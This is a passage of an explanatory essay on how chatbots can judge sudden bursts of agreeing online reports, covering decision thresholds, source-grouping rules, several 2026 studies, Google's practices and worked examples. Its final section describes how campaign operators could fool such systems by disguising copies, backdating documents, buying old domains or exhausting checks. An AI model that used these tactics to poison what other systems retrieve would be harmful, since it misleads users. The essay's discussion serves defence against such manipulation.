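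### What an hour's delay costs

Repeating a false report early also does damage, as the accusations against Mallinson show, and the harm can reach beyond the person who asked. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes a case in which a chatbot reportedly fed false information into an American intelligence report. That information came from the chatbot rather than from a burst, but an unchecked rumour could get into a report in the same way.

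How long to wait depends on what the user would do with the answer. If waiting is impossible, acting on a report is worthwhile when

p × (harm avoided if it is true) > (1 − p) × (harm caused if it is false)

where p is the probability that the report is true. Suppose posts say that a dam has failed above a town, and p is only 20%. An immediate warning would prevent 50 units of harm if the dam has failed, while a needless evacuation would cost one unit. Acting is then worthwhile whenever p is above about 2%. For the name of an attacker the stakes are reversed. A correct name is worth perhaps one unit to a curious reader, and a wrong one could cost an innocent person 50, so p would have to be above 98%.

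Waiting is usually possible and brings better evidence. Suppose an hour of checking would settle either question. Because the water is getting closer, a warning about the dam would prevent only 30 units of harm after one hour and five after two. The correct name would lose only a tenth of its original value each hour. The table shows the expected benefit of each choice.

| Question | Answer now | Wait one hour | Wait two hours |
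|---|---|---|---|
| Has the dam failed? | 9.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Who was the attacker? | −39.8 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The best choice is to pass on the dam report immediately, although it is probably false, and to withhold the name. A chatbot can pass on the report without endorsing it by saying that many people are reporting a failure, that nobody has confirmed it, and that people downstream should move to higher ground while they find out whether it is true.

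These numbers are based on the simplistic assumption that every false warning does the same harm. People who have evacuated for nothing several times may ignore the next warning. A false warning also does more harm when the correction is slow. In January 2018, the state of Hawaii mistakenly sent out an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

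There is most reason to doubt reports in the first minutes after an event, but that is also when a warning is most useful. After the Southport attack, a chatbot could have withheld the name circulating for the suspect during the 19 hours between its first appearance and the police denial, without harming its users in almost any way. If it had treated reports of the attack itself as doubtful for even one of those hours, someone nearby could have walked towards the danger.

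Delay eventually does little harm, even for warnings, because the danger has passed or the authorities have spoken. But by then a chatbot has already given its early answers, and it doesn't normally go back to correct them. Someone whom ChatGPT told at 9am that Maduro was still in power would have learned of the mistake only by asking again or seeing the news elsewhere.

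## Rules a model could follow

A chatbot that encounters sudden agreement needs a rule that limits how often it believes false claims or dismisses true ones. The table compares six candidate rules.

| Rule | What it needs | What it produces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | Only the reports | Belief that rises with every page | Copies pass for confirmation |
| Count each origin once | A grouping of reports by origin | One vote per origin | Wastes evidence when reports from one origin err separately |
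| Discount by estimated dependence | The grouping, plus an estimate of how related the errors are | Partial credit for related reports | The estimate is often a guess |
| Require a long-established source | Registration dates and publishing records | Acceptance or rejection | New witnesses and newsrooms, and old outlets that copy a mistake |
| Wait | The time of the earliest report | No answer yet | Warnings come too late, and slow campaigns outlast the delay |
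| Treat a burst as a trigger for checking | A burst detector and somewhere to look | A search for better evidence, with belief unchanged until it returns | The search takes time and may find nothing, or something planted |

Some of these rules can be combined. For example, a system could discount related reports and also start a check whenever it detects a burst.

### What counting each origin once costs

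Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once makes some of the best models worse. They built 2,976 test cases from their model of two sources with three reporters each. Each prompt gave the starting probability, the accuracy of a single report (65%), the correlation between reports from one source, and which reports shared a source. This was enough to calculate the exact probability of the hidden answer.

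The researchers scored each response by the squared gap between the model's probability and the correct one. They then repeated every case with an added instruction: "for each source, use only its earliest original report and count it once". The table shows how much the instruction reduced the error, so negative numbers mean the error increased.

| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
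| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

A squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points. Opus and Sol had almost no error before the instruction. They then followed it exactly in all 2,976 cases, so their error became the same as the rule's.

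The rule is flawed because reports can share a source and still go wrong separately. If three people read the same correct departure board from a distance, and each independently misreads it 35% of the time, each reading is fresh evidence about the board. This corresponds to a correlation of 0 in the test, and a model that counts only one reading loses the evidence from the other two. At a correlation of 1, the reports are copies, so the rule loses no evidence.

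The instruction helped Haiku at high correlations because, without it, Haiku gave three agreeing copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. Luna, by contrast, often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. Its improvement did not come from obeying the instruction. At a correlation of 0, Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability.

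Much of the harm comes from using the *earliest* report. If a source gives three reports and the earliest disagrees with the other two, the rule discards the majority. Shao and colleagues calculated the error of several rules without running any model.

| Rule, followed perfectly | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Use each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
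| Use the majority of each source's reports | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Giving each source one vote therefore works much better if the vote matches the majority of that source's reports. This rule beats counting every report at all the levels tested except 0.

The researchers also tried a vaguer note, telling the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note never increased any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002, but it did little for Haiku, reducing its error at full correlation by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction.

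These models were given the correlation, but a chatbot reading the web doesn't know it. With the exact figures, Opus and Sol both matched the full-information answer in all 998 cases. When the researchers withheld the figures and described the dependence in words, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Shao and colleagues recommend that before developers adopt an instruction, they test each model with and without it on questions with known answers. Their whole test of the four models cost less than $100.

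Grouping evidence by source seems to work better in a test on medical claims. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim, such as "the drug erenumab reduces migraines", and a report from one clinical trial. They then added either a later analysis of the same trial or a report from a separate one. On three such claims, GPT-5.5 always identified the separate trial when asked, but in another task it always counted the later analysis as independent confirmation. On two further claims, it made this mistake in four of five attempts, but never when told to combine evidence by trial.

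The two results are compatible. Krishna and colleagues asked whether a paper was a second study, and a later analysis of the same patients is not one. Shao and colleagues measured how much belief should change, and a related report can justify some change even if it isn't a second study.

### Grouping reports before a model reads them

Any rule based on the origins of reports depends on grouping those reports correctly. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested the effect of wrong grouping. They gave four small open-weight models 160 words in favour of one answer, either as one record or split into four. When all the words came from one source, splitting them raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record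 lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Wrongly merging reports can therefore reduce support for a true claim about as much as wrongly splitting them increases support for a false one.

Layout caused part of this, because four records have more headings than one record does. With identical layouts, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and four of the 16 were not clearly different from zero.

Liu and colleagues propose removing exact copies within a group, keeping the passages that differ, and limiting how much each group can contribute in total. This keeps details that a filter showing only each group's earliest page would lose. The method guarantees what goes into the model, but not how the model responds. In a test with invented products, splitting one campaign's message into four records helped the campaign with three models and hurt it with the fourth.

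Training could make the response more reliable. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on invented cases that stated which earlier report each new report came from. The training penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only passed on old evidence. It also penalised the model if the effect of new evidence depended on how long a chain of repetition came before it.

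Other copies of the models, trained only on correct probabilities, served as a comparison. After eight rounds of repetition, answers from the comparison version of Qwen3-4B had drifted by 1.01 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%. With the new training, the drift was 0.09, enough to turn 50% into 52%. The new training also made the model much better at telling a new observation from a repeated one in closely matched reports, so it had not simply learned to ignore further reports. Phi-4-mini improved by similar amounts.

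The new method also used nearly twice as many versions of each case, which may explain some of the gain. More importantly, every stated link between reports was correct, so a model trained to trust such links could be easier to fool when a campaign supplies false ones.

### Looking for evidence against an agreement

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested checking answers when they agree. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each medical exam question eight times. On one standard set, the eight answers agreed immediately on 59% of the questions, and 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

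For each unanimous answer, the system searched for documents with evidence against it, showed them to the model and asked the question again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it any documents changed none of the 746 answers.

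The check is informative, but less decisive than those percentages suggest. In a version with a neutral instruction, 12% of the 100 wrong answers changed, along with 3.6% of the 646 right ones. That is about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones, so about 34% of the changed answers had been wrong, compared with 13% of all answers and about 12% of the unchanged ones. Because most of the changed answers had been right, a change is a good reason to ask a clinician but a poor reason to adopt the new answer.

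Wang and colleagues combined the check with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another. The system could then answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%. The check took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers.

Fast agreement was also more reliable than slow agreement in this test. Answers that were unanimous immediately were wrong 13% of the time, while those that took four rounds of discussion were wrong 58% of the time. Hard questions probably take longer to settle, and the system's prompt also pushed the model towards agreement in later rounds. Sudden agreement was therefore not a warning sign, at least for repeated answers from one model.

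### What search engines and AI companies do

Google already applies several of these rules to limit how much space copies can fill in search results. According to its guide to ranking systems, Google shows only the most relevant of several very similar pages, places original reporting ahead of pages that cite it, and usually lists no more than two pages from one site.

In a crisis, Google appears to favour pages that are both new and authoritative. A search for "earthquake" normally returns advice on preparation, according to the same guide, but may return fresh news after a recent earthquake. MediaPost's *Breaking Mass Shooting News Prompted Google To Tweak Algorithm* quotes Pandu Nayak, who worked on the search engine, as saying that its algorithm gives "authority" more weight when it detects that a "bad event" is taking place. Google also says it puts more emphasis on expertise and trustworthiness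 for health and crisis topics. A new page from an established outlet therefore has an advantage over one from an unknown site, which benefits only from being fresh. This should keep out many planted stories, though it should also put new local newsrooms at some disadvantage.

Google also has a version of the waiting rule. In 2021, it announced a notice for topics that are changing rapidly and that a range of sources has not yet covered. The notice reads in part, "It looks like these results are changing quickly," and suggests checking back later. Google later added a similar notice for searches where it has little confidence in the results overall. Users can still see the results in both cases, so a false alarm does them much less harm than a refusal to answer would.

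Other Google features treat agreement as a good sign. Google identifies top stories mainly from what publishers are writing about. It also checks some highlighted answers for a consensus among high-quality sources. Restricting the check to good sources makes manipulation harder, but good newspapers can still repeat a mistake from the same news agency.

AI companies' published guidelines for their models are more general. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites and to express calibrated uncertainty. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and a confident wrong answer last. Both documents leave the model to decide how much weight to give ten web pages that agree.

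### Separating belief from the answer

A chatbot that is unsure whether a claim is true can still tell the user who is reporting it, since when, and what nobody has confirmed. "Forty sites have carried this since Tuesday, nearly all of them citing one blog post, and no hospital has confirmed it" is useful whether or not the claim is true. The number of original sources matters because a user told only that the claim was "widely reported" would probably mistake the copies for confirmation.

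Unnecessary caution is an error too. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading guide under which an AI agent fails for claiming more than its sources support, and also for "adding unnecessary uncertainty to well-evidenced facts". For example, a chatbot should stop calling an earthquake unconfirmed once seismologists have confirmed it.

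Attributing a claim doesn't always make it safe to repeat. If thousands of accounts name an innocent man as a murderer, a chatbot that reports what they are posting spreads the accusation. It can instead say that names are circulating and that the police have not confirmed any of them.

### Two bursts, one procedure

The following example applies one procedure to two bursts of agreement. In each case, the burst only starts the procedure. The details and numbers are invented, and the procedure has not been tested.

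| Question | A strong earthquake near a city | A heartburn pill prevents dementia |
|---|---|---|
| What appeared? | 400 posts and 30 pages in ten minutes | 300 posts and 40 pages in two days |
| Timing: would the truth produce agreement now? | Yes, people would feel the shaking | Only with new evidence, and a search finds no new trial |
| Source age | Accounts opened over 12 years | 28 of the 40 sites registered in one month |
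| Clustering | No record of the accounts acting together | 39 of the sites have repeatedly published the same stories within hours of each other |
| Copying | 30 pages repeat one news alert, but the posts describe different streets and damage | The same 39 sites misspell a doctor's name in the same way |
| What remains after grouping? | One news alert and many separate witnesses | One coordinated group and one blog that cites a study in mice |

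Suppose the odds of a strong earthquake near this city on a given day are 1 to 10,000. The news alert has a likelihood ratio of 20. The witnesses together have a ratio of 500, which is far less than 400 fully independent reports would deserve. The odds become

1/10,000 × 20 × 500 = 1

or a probability of 50%. The system now checks a public earthquake catalogue. Within 20 minutes, a real earthquake of this size would appear there 99% of the time, and a false entry would appear 0.1% of the time. An entry raises the probability to 99.9%, while no entry after 20 minutes lowers it to about 1%.

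The chatbot should answer immediately rather than wait 20 minutes. It can say that many people have described strong shaking since 2.02pm and that no seismological agency has confirmed an earthquake yet. It can also give the usual safety advice, then update its answer if the user asks again.

For the pill, suppose the starting probability is 2%. The coordinated group gets a ratio of 1, because its operator would have published the claim whether or not it was true. The mouse study has a ratio of 1.5. The system then looks for completed trials in people and finds none. If the pill worked, there would be a 30% chance that a trial had shown it by now, compared with 1% if it didn't. The lack of a trial therefore has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or 0.71. Together these give

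2/98 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.71 = 0.022

which is a probability of about 2%, almost exactly where it began. The chatbot can tell the user that nearly all the sites appear to be connected, that the only study it found was in mice, and that it found no trial in people.

A chatbot with ordinary web search could answer most of the questions in the table, but it would need records from its developer to answer the one about clustering.

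### How a campaign would adapt

An operator who knows that a system groups copies will make them look different. Liu and colleagues simulated this by rewriting one campaign's brief as four texts in different genres. Two standard methods for matching text missed every connection. A method that compares meaning found the connections and kept separate sources apart, but the researchers had built the texts from templates, which probably made the task easier. They also prove a limit much like Bara's, that we can't always tell from text alone where it came from.

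Grouping also gives an operator a way to attack true reports. Shao and colleagues note that if the system uses only the earliest report from each source, whoever controls the order of arrival controls that source's vote. An operator might also publish a backdated document that makes several honest reports look like copies of it, so that the system wrongly merges them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a claim lost up to 32 points when reports were wrongly merged.

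Age requirements for sources encourage operators to buy old domains or impersonate old outlets. Rules that require waiting encourage them to start earlier, or to flood a true story with contradictory claims so that it looks unsettled for longer. An operator could also start hundreds of harmless bursts of agreement to use up the checks a system can run. The system could limit this by first checking the claims that somebody is about to act on.

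An opponent may also try to discredit a true claim by having crude fake accounts support it. A system largely avoids this problem if it gives those accounts a ratio of 1 and keeps them separate from the genuine supporters.

Checks are hardest to defeat when the evidence comes from a source the operator can't write to. An operator can easily post 400 fake accounts of shaking, but has practically no way to make seismometers in several countries record the same earthquake. Medical evidence is less secure, because anyone can put a fake study on a website, and even a real entry in a trial registry may show only that someone planned a trial. For the pill, the system would need to find results from a completed trial and confirm them with the hospital that ran it.
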